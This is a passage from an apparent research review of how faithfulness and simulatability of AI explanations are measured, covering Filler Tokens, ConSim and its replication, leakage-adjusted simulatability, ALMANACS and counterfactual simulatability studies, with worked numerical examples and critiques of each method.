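The simplest scoring rule, whether the answer changes, was no better than chance for Filler Tokens. With Qwen, it scored 0.500 on fact-checking, while the fall in confidence scored 0.828. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a way to make chains of thought more faithful, still uses the simple rule, reporting the share of 500 answers that change when dots replace the reasoning. An average over 500 questions may reveal a difference between two models even if the rule can't separate two explanations of one answer. But a model that can reach the answer without the reasoning will give the same answer either way, so a low share does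 not prove that the reasoning was false.

The example also suggests that the name Filler Tokens is somewhat misleading. The metric subtracts the same 0.90 for both explanations, which doesn't affect which one scores higher. As long as both explanations lead to the same answer and the dots have the same effect, the explanation that makes the model more confident scores higher. In most of the experiments, the planted fact was a sentence in the model's instructions. The faithful explanation agreed with that sentence and the unfaithful one contradicted it, so a metric could do well by detecting the contradiction.

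Zaman and Srivastava's own check points to the same problem. On fact-checking, picking the explanation to which the model assigned a higher probability identified the faithful one almost every time, more often than any of the metrics did. Yet probability is not normally a measure of faithfulness, since a model can assign a high probability to a false account of its reasoning.

Two further experiments with Qwen make the advantage of Filler Tokens look fragile. In one, Zaman and Srivastava planted the facts by altering the model's internal numbers instead of its instructions. Diagnosticity fell from 0.828 to 0.498 on fact-checking and from 0.630 to 0.496 on counting. The alterations often failed to take hold for fact-checking, which may explain the first drop, but for counting they took hold better than the instructions had.

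In the other experiment, the models wrote their own explanations, and Filler Tokens scored between 0.485 and 0.528 on the four tasks. Paraphrasing did best overall, with scores from 0.510 to 0.670. In the counting and analogy tasks, the explanations often omitted the planted facts, so some pairs may not have contained both a faithful and an unfaithful explanation. Zaman and Srivastava report no significant difference between the two kinds of explanation. But a fall from 0.828 to 0.485 on fact-checking is large, and researchers want to score the explanations that models write themselves.

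The metrics did not consistently improve with model size. In chat-trained versions of Qwen with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, Filler Tokens scored 0.578, 0.692 and 0.538 on fact-checking. All of these models are small or old by 2026 standards, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

### Tests that leave the explanation intact

Several of these metrics damage the explanation and measure the effect on the model, which creates the same problem as removing pixels. The model's confidence may fall because a row of dots or half a sentence is unusual input. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced all the reasoning with a single short run of symbols, rather than three dots for every character, Filler Tokens improved on every task except counting.

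*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by working with the model's internal computations instead of damaged text. Another kind of test puts a hint in the question and checks whether the explanation mentions that the model used it. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, warn against relying on hint tests alone, because an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the hint. They recommend several kinds of test, including those that damage the reasoning.

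*LIBERTy* offers another source of known answers. Its texts, which include job applications and descriptions of patients, are generated from an explicit causal model. Researchers can change one thing, such as an applicant's age, and generate a matching text in which everything that depends on age changes too. The difference between a language model's outputs for the two texts shows how much age affected them. An explanation that ranks age above education is wrong if education had the larger effect. So far, researchers have used the benchmark to compare explanation methods, which showed much room for improvement, but the same measured effects could also show which faithfulness scores detect a wrong ranking.

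## Language models as stand-ins for study participants

A language model can take a simulatability test from written instructions, much as a person does, so it doesn't need the training on labelled examples that SimEvals requires. Poché and colleagues used this idea to build ConSim, which compares explanations of text classifiers on a scale that no user study could reach. A September 2026 replication, partly by the same researchers, reproduced ConSim's ranking of explanations but found two ways a simulator can score well without learning anything about how the classifier works.

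### How ConSim tests an explanation

The task models in ConSim sort short texts into classes, such as biographies by profession or film reviews into positive and negative. The explanations are concept-based, which means they describe the classifier's internal numbers using a limited set of concepts. Each concept is a direction in those numbers, found by a mathematical method. Readers can't interpret a direction on its own, so ConSim describes it by the five words that activate it most. The explanation lists the concepts that count for or against each class. For "dentist", it might list a concept whose words include "teeth, dentistry, D.D.S." and mark it as strongly in favour.

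The simulator, a language model, goes through three phases:

- **Initial phase:** it receives a description of the task and, in some versions, the main concepts for each class.
- **Learning phase:** it sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some versions, the concepts behind each output.
- **Evaluation phase:** it predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, with no explanations of them.

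The score is the share of new texts on which the simulator matches the classifier. The baseline is the same test without concepts. As in the study by Hase and Bansal, the classifier is right on half of the texts and wrong on the rest, so that knowing the correct answers isn't enough to predict its outputs.

Some classifiers and texts are harder to predict than others, so scores from different settings aren't comparable. Poché and colleagues therefore compared methods setting by setting. One method beats another if it scores higher in at least half of the settings they share, with ties counting as half a win, and the ranking depends on how many other methods each one beats. The size of a win doesn't matter. If method A scores 1 point higher than B in 60 settings and 5 points lower in 40, A beats B, although B's average is 1.4 points higher.

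The table gives the ranks with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator. "Single neurons" means treating each of the classifier's internal numbers as a separate concept.

| Source of the concepts | All settings | Professions | IMDB reviews | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
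| Independent component analysis (ICA) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Single neurons | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

PCA and SVD ranked below the no-explanation baseline, and on IMDB reviews only NMF ranked above it. Explanations made no detectable difference when GPT-4o-mini could see the real class names, and clearly helped only when ConSim replaced those names with labels such as "Class_0".

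Two versions of Gemini 1.5 produced nearly the same ranking on a subset of the tests, so the ranking is not specific to GPT-4o-mini. But language models trained on similar text may share tendencies that people don't have. No people took the test, and Poché and colleagues concede there is no proof that people would produce a similar ranking.

### A ranking that holds and gains that are small

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ConSim with new classifiers, more datasets and four newer simulators. With Qwen-3.5-9B, they found broadly the same order as before, with the sparse autoencoder first, ICA and a variant of NMF next, and PCA and SVD still near the bottom. Poché and Jourdan worked on both papers, so this is not an independent replication, and they had little incentive to look for faults in their own method.

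They then tested two more kinds of explanation with the class names visible: feature attributions, which mark the important words, and rationales, which are justifications written by a language model. With Qwen, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, average scores were mostly between 0.64 and 0.68, with or without explanations. Concepts typically added one to three points. Attributions helped significantly only with Qwen, and rationales did not help reliably with any of the three models.

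With Llama-3.1-8B, most of the explanations significantly lowered the score. The replication suggests that Llama's results could be set aside because it was the weakest simulator. That may be right, but excluding the only simulator with different results guarantees that the rest will be consistent.

The differences between the ranked methods are small. When the class names were visible, the sparse autoencoder beat each of the other concept methods in 60% to 66% of matched comparisons, but its average lead was only 1.3 to 1.8 points. LIME ranked first among ten attribution methods with an average lead of at most 0.4 points, and none of the 45 pairwise differences between these methods was significant.

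Checking differences of this size on people would be almost impossible. If people were right about 65% of the time, a user study would need roughly 16,000 independent answers per explanation to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 points. If each participant answered 20 questions, that would take about 800 participants per explanation. A difference of 1.5 points is probably also too small to justify choosing one explanation over another.

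### Where a score of 0.7 comes from

One baseline gave the simulator only a description of the task and the class names, with no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behaviour. The simulator still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

A simulator that always gave the correct class would score 0.5, because it would match the classifier on the half that the classifier got right and on none of the errors. To score 0.7, it must also match some errors. Suppose there are 100 test texts, 50 of which the classifier got right. A score of 0.7 means 70 matches. At most 50 of them can be on the texts the classifier got right, so at least 20 must be on the 50 errors, which is 40%. In general, if a is the share of correct outputs that the simulator matches and e is the share of errors it matches, then

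score = (a + e) / 2, so e = 2 × score − a ≥ 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4

If the simulator matches only 90% of the correct outputs, it must match half of the errors.

Poché and colleagues describe this as a shortcut, in which simulators rely on what they already know about the classification task. They sometimes say the simulators solve the task directly, but that can't fully explain the results, since a perfect solver would score only 0.5. The simulator and the classifier must often make the same mistake. For example, a surgeon's biography that mentions only hospitals and patients could lead both to answer "physician". Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the datasets' labels, in which case both models were right.

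Given only the class names, each simulator labeled more than 90% of the IMDB reviews correctly. But the simulators matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of reviews, whatever the prompt contained, so they had learned almost nothing about the classifier.

This makes it risky to assume that people would show the same small gains. A participant who doesn't share the classifier's mistakes may start closer to 0.5 than a language model does, and so have more to gain from an explanation. A person could also gain less than a language model, because they may find a list of concepts harder to use.

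The small gains could mean that the explanations contain little a simulator couldn't guess, or that they contain useful information it doesn't use. The replication gives some support to the second possibility, because the pattern appeared with three kinds of explanation and three simulators. Changing the prompt also changed few answers, with average agreement between any two prompts ranging from 77% to 90%. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even where it would disagree, generally made the scores worse.

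In the replication, the sparse autoencoder and SVD had the same average score, 0.712, on a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, although their main concepts for "dentist" were very different. The sparse autoencoder's included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while SVD's was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", marked as counting against the class. The equal scores could mean that the simulator made no use of the words, but they are weak evidence of that. People already know that dentists work on teeth, and neither list helps to predict when the classifier will mistake a dentist for a physician. An explanation could describe the classifier accurately without telling the reader anything new.

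Explanations helped most on an emotion dataset whose classes, such as anger and annoyance, are hard to tell apart. The simulators did worse on it without help, so they had more to learn from the examples and explanations.

### Winning by naming the hidden class

ConSim hid the class names to prevent this shortcut. If the classes are called Class_0, Class_1 and Class_2, a simulator can't choose the label by recognising a surgeon's biography alone. But it can then improve its score just by learning which label stands for which profession.

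Suppose a simulator recognises all three professions perfectly but has no other information about the classifier. If it has to guess which label means "surgeon", it will match the classifier about a third of the time. If it is told what the labels mean, it will match every output that the classifier got right, and score 50%. An explanation that reveals the labels' meanings adds about 17 points without conveying anything about how the classifier makes its predictions. The examples in the learning phase could also reveal these meanings, but the pattern is hard to see because the classifier misclassified roughly half of them.

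Poché and colleagues tested for this with a deliberately empty explanation called classes-as-concepts, whose only concepts are the class names. It might explain the output "Class_0" with the concept "surgeon". When the real class names were visible, it scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation, a difference that was not significant. When the names were hidden, it beat no explanation by 13.8 points and also beat every real method, with its smallest lead, 2.2 points, over the sparse autoencoder.

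This undermines the main positive result of the original ConSim paper, where explanations clearly helped only when the class names were hidden. NMF and the sparse autoencoder may have ranked high partly because their words revealed the classes. "Teeth" and "dentistry" identify a dentist, while "scholarship" and "faculty" do not. Removing the class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, since a synonym can reveal a class just as well. Participants in a user study normally know the class names, so an explanation that only reveals them would not help.

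The replication recommends that researchers

- include more of the classifier's errors in the test, since these are what distinguish it from a model that simply gets the answers right;
- include a baseline like classes-as-concepts, to see how far leakage alone can raise a score;
- use several simulators, report each one separately and prefer the more capable ones;
- repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of each difference as well as its significance;
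- choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from what it already knows.

The advice to prefer capable simulators may have a drawback. A better language model might work out where the classifier goes wrong, but it might also solve the classification task even more reliably, as happened with the film reviews. The replication can't settle this, because its simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no reasoning before they answered. It also used well-known tasks that were probably in the simulators' training data. The results may not apply to the much larger models of 2026 or to unfamiliar tasks.

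### Correcting a score for leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had tried to measure leakage several years earlier in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They studied explanations written by language models for two tasks: answering multiple-choice questions that require common sense, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. As the simulator, they used another language model trained on the task model's outputs. The simulator was given the explanation during the test, so an explanation that just restated the answer would look very helpful.

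They did not discard explanations that leak, because good explanations often do. By the simulator's estimate, about 85% of explanations written by people leaked the answer in the first task and about 97% in the second. Instead, they scored leaking and non-leaking explanations separately. The simulator predicts each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator is right from the explanation alone. For each item i,

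gainᵢ = 1[ right from input and explanation ] − 1[ right from input alone ]

LAS = ½ × (average gain over leaking items + average gain over non-leaking items)

Each bracket equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise, so an item's gain is −1, 0 or 1. An invented four-item example shows what the adjustment does.

| Item | Right from explanation alone (leaks) | Right from input alone | Right from both | Gain |
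|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | +1 |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | +1 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | −1 |

Without the adjustment, the explanations raise accuracy from 2 out of 4 to 3 out of 4, a gain of 25 percentage points. But they help only when they give the answer away. The average gain is 2/3 for the three leaking items and −1 for the other item, so LAS = ½ × (2/3 − 1) ≈ −0.17.

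The adjustment made a large difference. On the sentence task, the simulator correctly predicted 93.7% of outputs with explanations from one of the models and 98.4% with explanations written by people, a gap of 4.7 points. The corresponding LAS scores were −15.8 and +4.3, a gap of 20.1 points.

The example also shows a weakness, since a single item determines half the score. If 97% of explanations leak, the 30 or so in every 1,000 that don't leak count for as much as the other 970. The sorting is also imperfect, because a simulator that guesses among three answers will be right a third of the time, and some explanations that reveal nothing will therefore count as leaking.

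Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, object that heavy leakage can overwhelm the averaging, and that changing the simulator can change an explanation's score. They also tested LAS on deliberately bad explanations. Their program normally wrote an explanation from a picture, a sentence about the picture, and a label for how the two were related. When they gave it only the label, which does not show what the case is about, its explanations had a LAS of 0.068, compared with 0.047 for explanations based on all three. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but a good measure should have fallen sharply. The rival measure that Sia and colleagues proposed did fall, from 0.126 to −0.245.

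ConSim avoids this kind of leakage by withholding explanations of the test items. Its problems with hidden names show that leakage can also occur when explanations of the training examples reveal what the labels mean.

### How well the leakage score matched people

Unlike ConSim, Hase and colleagues compared their simulator with people. Three people did the simulator's task on 600 items, each with the input alone, the explanation alone and both, for a total of 1,800 answers. The people and the simulator agreed much more on which explanations leaked (a rank correlation of 0.53) than on which ones helped (0.29).

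The second result is weak for individual items. In the published counts, the simulator and the people had the same gain (−1, 0 or 1) on 351 of the 600 items, or 58.5%. The people's gain was 0 on 438 items, so a program that always answered 0 would have agreed with them on 73%. Of the 159 explanations that helped the simulator, 50 helped the people.

Part of the disagreement comes from the design. No person saw the same item in more than one form, so each human gain compares one person's answer with another's, which adds a lot of noise. Hase and colleagues also chose items to include similar numbers of each kind of simulator result, so unusual cases were more common than in the full data. Both problems affect averages over many items less, and the averages may well agree better than the individual gains do. But the human answers came from three experts who designed the measure, not from typical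 participants.

In a second test, people recruited online rated explanations from 1 to 5. Hase and colleagues kept 902 ratings after removing unreliable raters, and these ratings did not track the gains. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. A simulator that predicted ratings well would therefore give higher scores to explanations that leak the answer, and LAS was designed to correct for this leakage.

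### Questions without a correct answer

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) dealt with one of the problems that the ConSim replication later identified. If a question has a correct answer, a simulator can often predict a good model's answer by working out the correct one. The benchmark therefore uses yes-or-no questions with no objective answer, on twelve safety-related topics such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and power-seeking by AI.

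Each question comes from a template, a short scenario with five blanks and 15 possible phrases for each. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so a simulator can't rely entirely on similar cases it has already seen. Mills and colleagues also kept the templates whose answers a simple statistical model predicted worst.

GPT-4 served as the simulator. For each test question, it saw the ten most similar training questions, with the task model's answers and explanations of them, but no explanation for the test question. It then estimated the probability that the task model would answer "yes". The main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimated probability q is from the true one, p:

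divergence = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

It is 0 for a perfect estimate and rises as the estimate gets worse. If the task model answers "yes" with 70% probability, an estimate of 60% gives about 0.02 and an estimate of 48% gives about 0.10.

Mills and colleagues tested two small task models and four kinds of explanation: similar questions with clearly different answers, the model's own written reasons, and two ways of marking important words. No kind of explanation beat the no-explanation baseline on average across the topics. On questions about the goals of language models, for example, GPT-4's divergence for one of the task models was 0.14 without explanations and between 0.13 and 0.17 with them.

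A result like this could mean that GPT-4 can't use explanations at all. To rule this out, Mills and colleagues gave it explanations they knew to be true and informative, and its predictions of new cases improved. The ConSim replication has no such check. Classes-as-concepts shows that an empty explanation can score best, but no test shows that a simulator would score much higher with an explanation of where the classifier goes wrong. Without such a test, a small gain could be due to a poor explanation or to a simulator that can't use a good one.

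Mills and colleagues also compared GPT-4's results with human evaluations and described the two as broadly consistent, with some disagreements. They recommend the benchmark as a complement to human studies. As in the fraud-detection studies, the agreement may be weak evidence, because explanations had little effect on GPT-4's results.

### The same questions for models and people

The original ConSim paper relies on Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, for evidence that language models can stand in for participants. They repeated a user study by Celar and Byrne with seven language models as the participants. In the study, an app judged either whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. The app's explanations were either causal, stating what led to the decision, or counterfactual,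 stating what would have changed it.

Participants first rated how helpful the explanation was in 16 cases. They then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases without explanations, and said how confident they were. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues gave the language models the same cases and questions. In some runs, a model could see its earlier answers, much as a participant could remember earlier cases. In other runs, it answered each case separately, with worked examples in the prompt to replace what a participant would have learned.

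The paper distinguishes between agreement with human participants on conclusions, such as which kind of explanation people find more helpful, and agreement on the ratings themselves. The models reproduced most of the original study's conclusions, but the result depended on which model answered, whether it could see its earlier answers, and how random its answers were. Without human results for comparison, a researcher would not know which of these settings to trust.

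This is modest support for ConSim. The study compared two ways of phrasing an explanation of an app's decision, while ConSim compares mathematical methods for extracting concepts from a classifier. The original study was also published before the language models were released, so its findings could have been in their training data.

Treating each run of a model as a separate participant, as Bombassei De Bona and colleagues did in one analysis, can also make statistical results misleading. Repeated runs of one model may vary much less than people do, or in different ways. A researcher can also easily add runs until even a tiny difference between two explanations becomes statistically significant, but that result would apply only to the model, not to a population of people.

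In September 2026, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues published a larger comparison, *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*. They asked 14 language models to rate explanations of film recommendations, and compared the ratings for a subset of the explanations with those of 216 people. The recommender finds a path from a user to a film, for instance through another film of the same genre. A language model turned this information into 18 types of explanation, which differed in what information the model received about the user and the recommender, and in whether it was instructed to aim for transparency.

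People and models rated the same six statements: the explanation was satisfying, would help to spot wrong recommendations, made the system more transparent, showed why the film was recommended, and was persuasive, and the recommendation was good and suited the user's taste. The models' ratings followed patterns similar to people's, and the two rankings correlated moderately. But agreement on the ratings themselves was low, and it varied a lot with the model's size and the statement.

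A moderate correlation may not be enough for choosing what to test on people, the use Wardatzky and colleagues have in mind. Suppose people rank five explanations A, B, C, D, E, and a language model ranks them B, C, A, E, D. The rank correlation is 0.6, but a researcher who tests only the model's top two will drop the explanation people like best. Testing the top three would include it. A model with this level of agreement is better suited to removing the worst candidates than to picking the best one.

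Some of the statements also make more sense for people, who can judge whether a film suits their taste, than for models, which can only guess at a taste from the prompt. Wardatzky and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test each statement before relying on a model's ratings, and to prefer larger models. One of the 14 raters, gpt-oss, also wrote the explanations. Earlier work that they cite found that language models tend to favour answers from their own family, so gpt-oss's ratings may be less trustworthy than the rest.

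These ratings are opinions, like the online ratings collected by Hase and colleagues, and they don't show whether anyone could predict the recommender's next choice. They also don't show whether the explanations were true, because neither the people nor the models reliably noticed false statements. Wardatzky and colleagues therefore recommend checking the facts separately.

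## Language models' explanations of their own behaviour

A language model can explain its own answers, either by writing out its reasoning first (a chain of thought) or by justifying the answer afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). In Zaman and Srivastava's tests, simulatability could not separate true explanations from false ones, because both led to the same answer. Counterfactual simulatability avoids this problem by testing whether an explanation helps predict the model's answers to other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind SimEvals, were the first to apply it to free-text explanations, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*

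In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, and explained that people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find there. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled the reader about how the model would answer a related question.

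### Precision and generality

The model first answers a starter question and explains its answer. Another language model then writes related questions. For each one, a person or a model judge works out what answer the explanation implies, or marks the question as unsettled if it implies none. The researchers then put the same questions to the first model and compute two scores:

precision = settled questions where the model gives the implied answer / all settled questions

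generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of settled questions

In an invented example, someone asks a model whether a candle would burn on the Moon. It answers "no" and explains that burning needs oxygen and the Moon has no air.

| Follow-up question | Implied answer | Model's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a match burn on the Moon? | No | No | Yes |
| Would a campfire burn underwater? | No | No | Yes |
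| Would a match burn on Mars? | No | Yes | No |
| Is the Moon colder than Mars? | Unsettled | No | – |
| Can astronauts jump higher on the Moon? | Unsettled | Yes | – |

Precision is 2/3, or 67%. Generality depends on how similar the questions are. One of the similarity measures Chen and colleagues used divides the number of words two questions share by the number of different words across both, ignoring common words such as "would" and "on". The two questions about matches share two of four words, so their similarity is 0.5. Each shares only one of five words, "burn", with the campfire question, so those similarities are 0.2. The average similarity is 0.3, so generality is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

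The wrong prediction about Mars may not be due to a flaw in the explanation. The reader knew that Mars has hardly any oxygen, but if the model's answer was based on the assumption that Mars has plenty, that answer is consistent with its explanation. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to use human knowledge for facts that an explanation leaves out, because finding out the model's assumptions would take too long.

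Precision also excludes the questions that the explanation doesn't settle. A reader who had to guess those two would expect to get three of the five right, or 60%. An explanation could have a precision of 100% by settling only the question about a match on the Moon. Hase and Bansal had prevented this by requiring a prediction for every input, while Chen and colleagues report generality alongside precision.

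Generality is related to coverage but can't replace it. In the example, coverage of the follow-up questions is 3/5. Generality depends only on how varied the settled questions are, not on how many there are, so an explanation that settles two unrelated questions out of ten can score higher than one that settles nine similar ones. Generality is closer to a count of the kinds of behaviour covered, like the number of driving strategies in the study by Huang and colleagues. The share of settled questions isn't a good estimate of coverage in real use either, because the program writes questions that the explanation is likely to settle. On one of the two tasks in the study, the explanations settled about 59% of the program's questions.

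### Agreement between judges

Chen and colleagues tested explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. One was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. In the other, the model predicted which of two replies to an online post people had preferred. Three online workers who had passed a qualifying exam judged each follow-up question.

The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

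| Task | Between people | People and GPT-4 | People and GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.339 |
| Preferred replies | 0.265 | 0.296 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. This is a low standard for the second task, where agreement between people had a kappa of only 0.265. If two people each split their answers evenly between two options, that kappa would mean they agreed on about 63% of questions. People often disagreed about whether an explanation implied any answer to a question. For example, after a model compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, annotators disagreed about whether this implied an answer to whether turtles outlive sharks.

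Because of these results, Chen and colleagues kept human judges for StrategyQA and used only GPT-4 for the preferred replies. Average precision was 79.8% on StrategyQA and 89.0% on the replies, although the models performed better on StrategyQA. They conclude that explanations aren't necessarily more precise on easier tasks. But the two tasks had different judges, and GPT-4 may fill gaps in an explanation the same way as the model it is judging, which would raise precision.

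The researchers checked their test by making the models justify answers the models had rejected. Precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect very bad explanations. Using the test, the researchers found no clear difference between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations.

Nobody took the test without explanations, so the precision figures don't show how much the explanations helped. The models answered 75.9% of the StrategyQA questions correctly. If the follow-up questions were about as hard, someone who ignored the explanations but knew the right answers would have matched the models' answers about 76% of the time, only 4 points below the average precision.

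### Precision and plausibility

People also rated how plausible each explanation was, judging its facts and logic. Chen and colleagues compared these ratings with precision across four explanations of each answer and found a correlation of 0.012 (0.021 by rank). Two people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so disagreement between raters can't account for the near-zero correlation with precision. Chen and colleagues infer that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

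The correlation is less conclusive than it looks. With about six settled questions per explanation, the measured precision of an explanation whose true precision is 80% would typically vary by about 16 points by chance, while the average precision of the four kinds of explanation differed by only 7 points. This noise would hide a modest link, though probably not a strong one. The result still fits Hase and Bansal's earlier finding that people's ratings of explanations did not predict their accuracy.

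### Summaries and medical advice

People cannot predict the exact wording of a news summary from an explanation of how a model writes summaries. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split each explanation into small units and checked whether each unit appeared in the new output. Suppose a model explains that its summaries include the key event, a quotation and the expected consequences. If a new article contains all three, the explanation is taken to imply that the summary will include them. If the summary includes the event and the quotation but not the consequences, precision is 2/3.

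Six students did the checking, three for news summaries and three for answers to medical questions from a Taiwanese health website. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the outputs, the explanations and the new inputs.

| | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, chain of thought | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, post-hoc | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generality, chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Generality, post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.26 |
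| Kappa between people | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Kappa, people and GPT-4 Turbo | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves better on tasks that depend on skill than on tasks that depend on knowledge. In medicine, one new detail, such as a caffeine supplement, can change the right advice completely. The same difference between skill and knowledge tasks appeared when GPT-4 Turbo checked three models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of the news explanations, so some of the difference may come from the test.

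The students saw the finished output and marked what it contained, which is much easier than predicting it. There was also no baseline. Almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so an explanation that includes this prediction will have high precision even though the reader learns nothing new about the model from it.

### The same test with and without explanations

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing baseline and tested both people and model judges, again using StrategyQA. In the first phase, participants saw a starter question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw the model's explanation of its first answer.

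Language models wrote three of the seven sets of follow-up questions. Each of the other four sets changed the starter question in one way, by adding a condition meant to reverse the answer, adding relevant facts, replacing a key word with a synonym or a broader term, or changing a word of degree such as "all" to "some". In one example of an added condition, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up question was whether they could if someone altered them to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

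The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. They predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups to 50 starter questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Hong and Roth describe this as a modest improvement, but they report no significance test, and chance could easily have produced it. If there were 700 answers in each phase, as the paper's figures suggest, and a fifth of them changed from right to wrong or wrong to right between phases, a difference of about 1.7 points would be typical even if explanations had no effect. No participants answered the questions a second time without explanations, so part of the gain could also come from seeing the questions twice. Participants' confidence rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, while their accuracy barely changed.

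The model judges gained far more, about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1, averaged over explanations by three models. But a judge could decline to answer, which counted as wrong, while people had to guess. The table compares people with GPT-4.1, whose figures are for GPT-4's chains of thought on the full set of questions, while people saw both kinds of explanation on a small subset.

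| Follow-up questions | People, without → with | GPT-4.1, without → with | Share GPT-4.1 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% → 54% | 48.8% → 69.3% | 59.1% → 79.9% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% → 47% | 66.0% → 80.9% | 76.8% → 91.9% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% → 58% | 60.2% → 78.2% | 70.7% → 89.6% |
| Reversing condition | 36% → 40% | 53.0% → 71.6% | 63.8% → 88.0% |
| Added facts | 76% → 82% | 82.2% → 83.2% | 96.3% → 96.7% |
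| Replaced word | 76% → 80% | 34.8% → 49.9% | 42.5% → 56.9% |
| Changed degree | 82% → 84% | 32.9% → 56.3% | 39.2% → 66.1% |

Most of GPT-4.1's gain came from answering more often. Its average accuracy in the table rises by 16 points, from 54% to 70%, but its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose only from 84% to 86%. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined to answer, its accuracy would have risen from about 72% to 79%. That 7-point gain is still larger than the 2-point gain for people, but a researcher who compared the published gains directly would have concluded that explanations helped GPT-4.1 eight times as much as they helped people.

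People and the judge, GPT-4.1, also differed in where explanations helped them. People gained most on questions with added facts, where GPT-4.1 gained least. People did best on questions with a changed word of degree, which GPT-4.1 usually declined to answer when it had no explanation. People's gains are too noisy to rank the seven question sets reliably, but they don't support the judge's ranking either.

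The model judges and people gave the same answer only slightly more often than coin flips would. The paper reports overall agreement of 60.1% without explanations and 59.1% with them, but these are the averages for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker judge. The published figures for GPT-4.1 average 56.6% both with and without explanations, so the stronger judge was, if anything, the worse stand-in for a person. The paper's tables also contain some errors. One row lists GPT-4.1 as answering 52.8% of the questions but getting 56.1% of all questions right, which is impossible because declined questions count as wrong.

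Participants' written reasons suggest that people did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up question, and had more trouble when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not addressed. After one such change, a participant could not tell whether the model would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800. Some persuasive but irrelevant explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction.

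### Rationales and highlighted evidence

In a later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth compared models' own explanations with feature attributions turned into sentences. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini, acting as the judge, then predicted the models' answers to another question about the same passage. No people took part, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely the judge's results would match people's.

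| Explanation | Average gain in exact matches |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 21.5 points |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 13.8 points |
| Sentence plus its most influential word or phrase | 8.6 points |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.5 points |
| Influential passage, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 2.1 points |
| Most influential word or phrase alone | −0.3 points |

The evidence helped the judge less when rewritten in more fluent prose than when quoted in a stiff template. Fluency might still matter to human readers, who saw neither version.

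The clear advantage of chains of thought is new, since neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth's January study had found one. It may depend more on the passages than on the models. When the judge used Llama's chain of thought to predict the other models' answers, the gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. About three quarters of the gain was therefore not specific to Llama.

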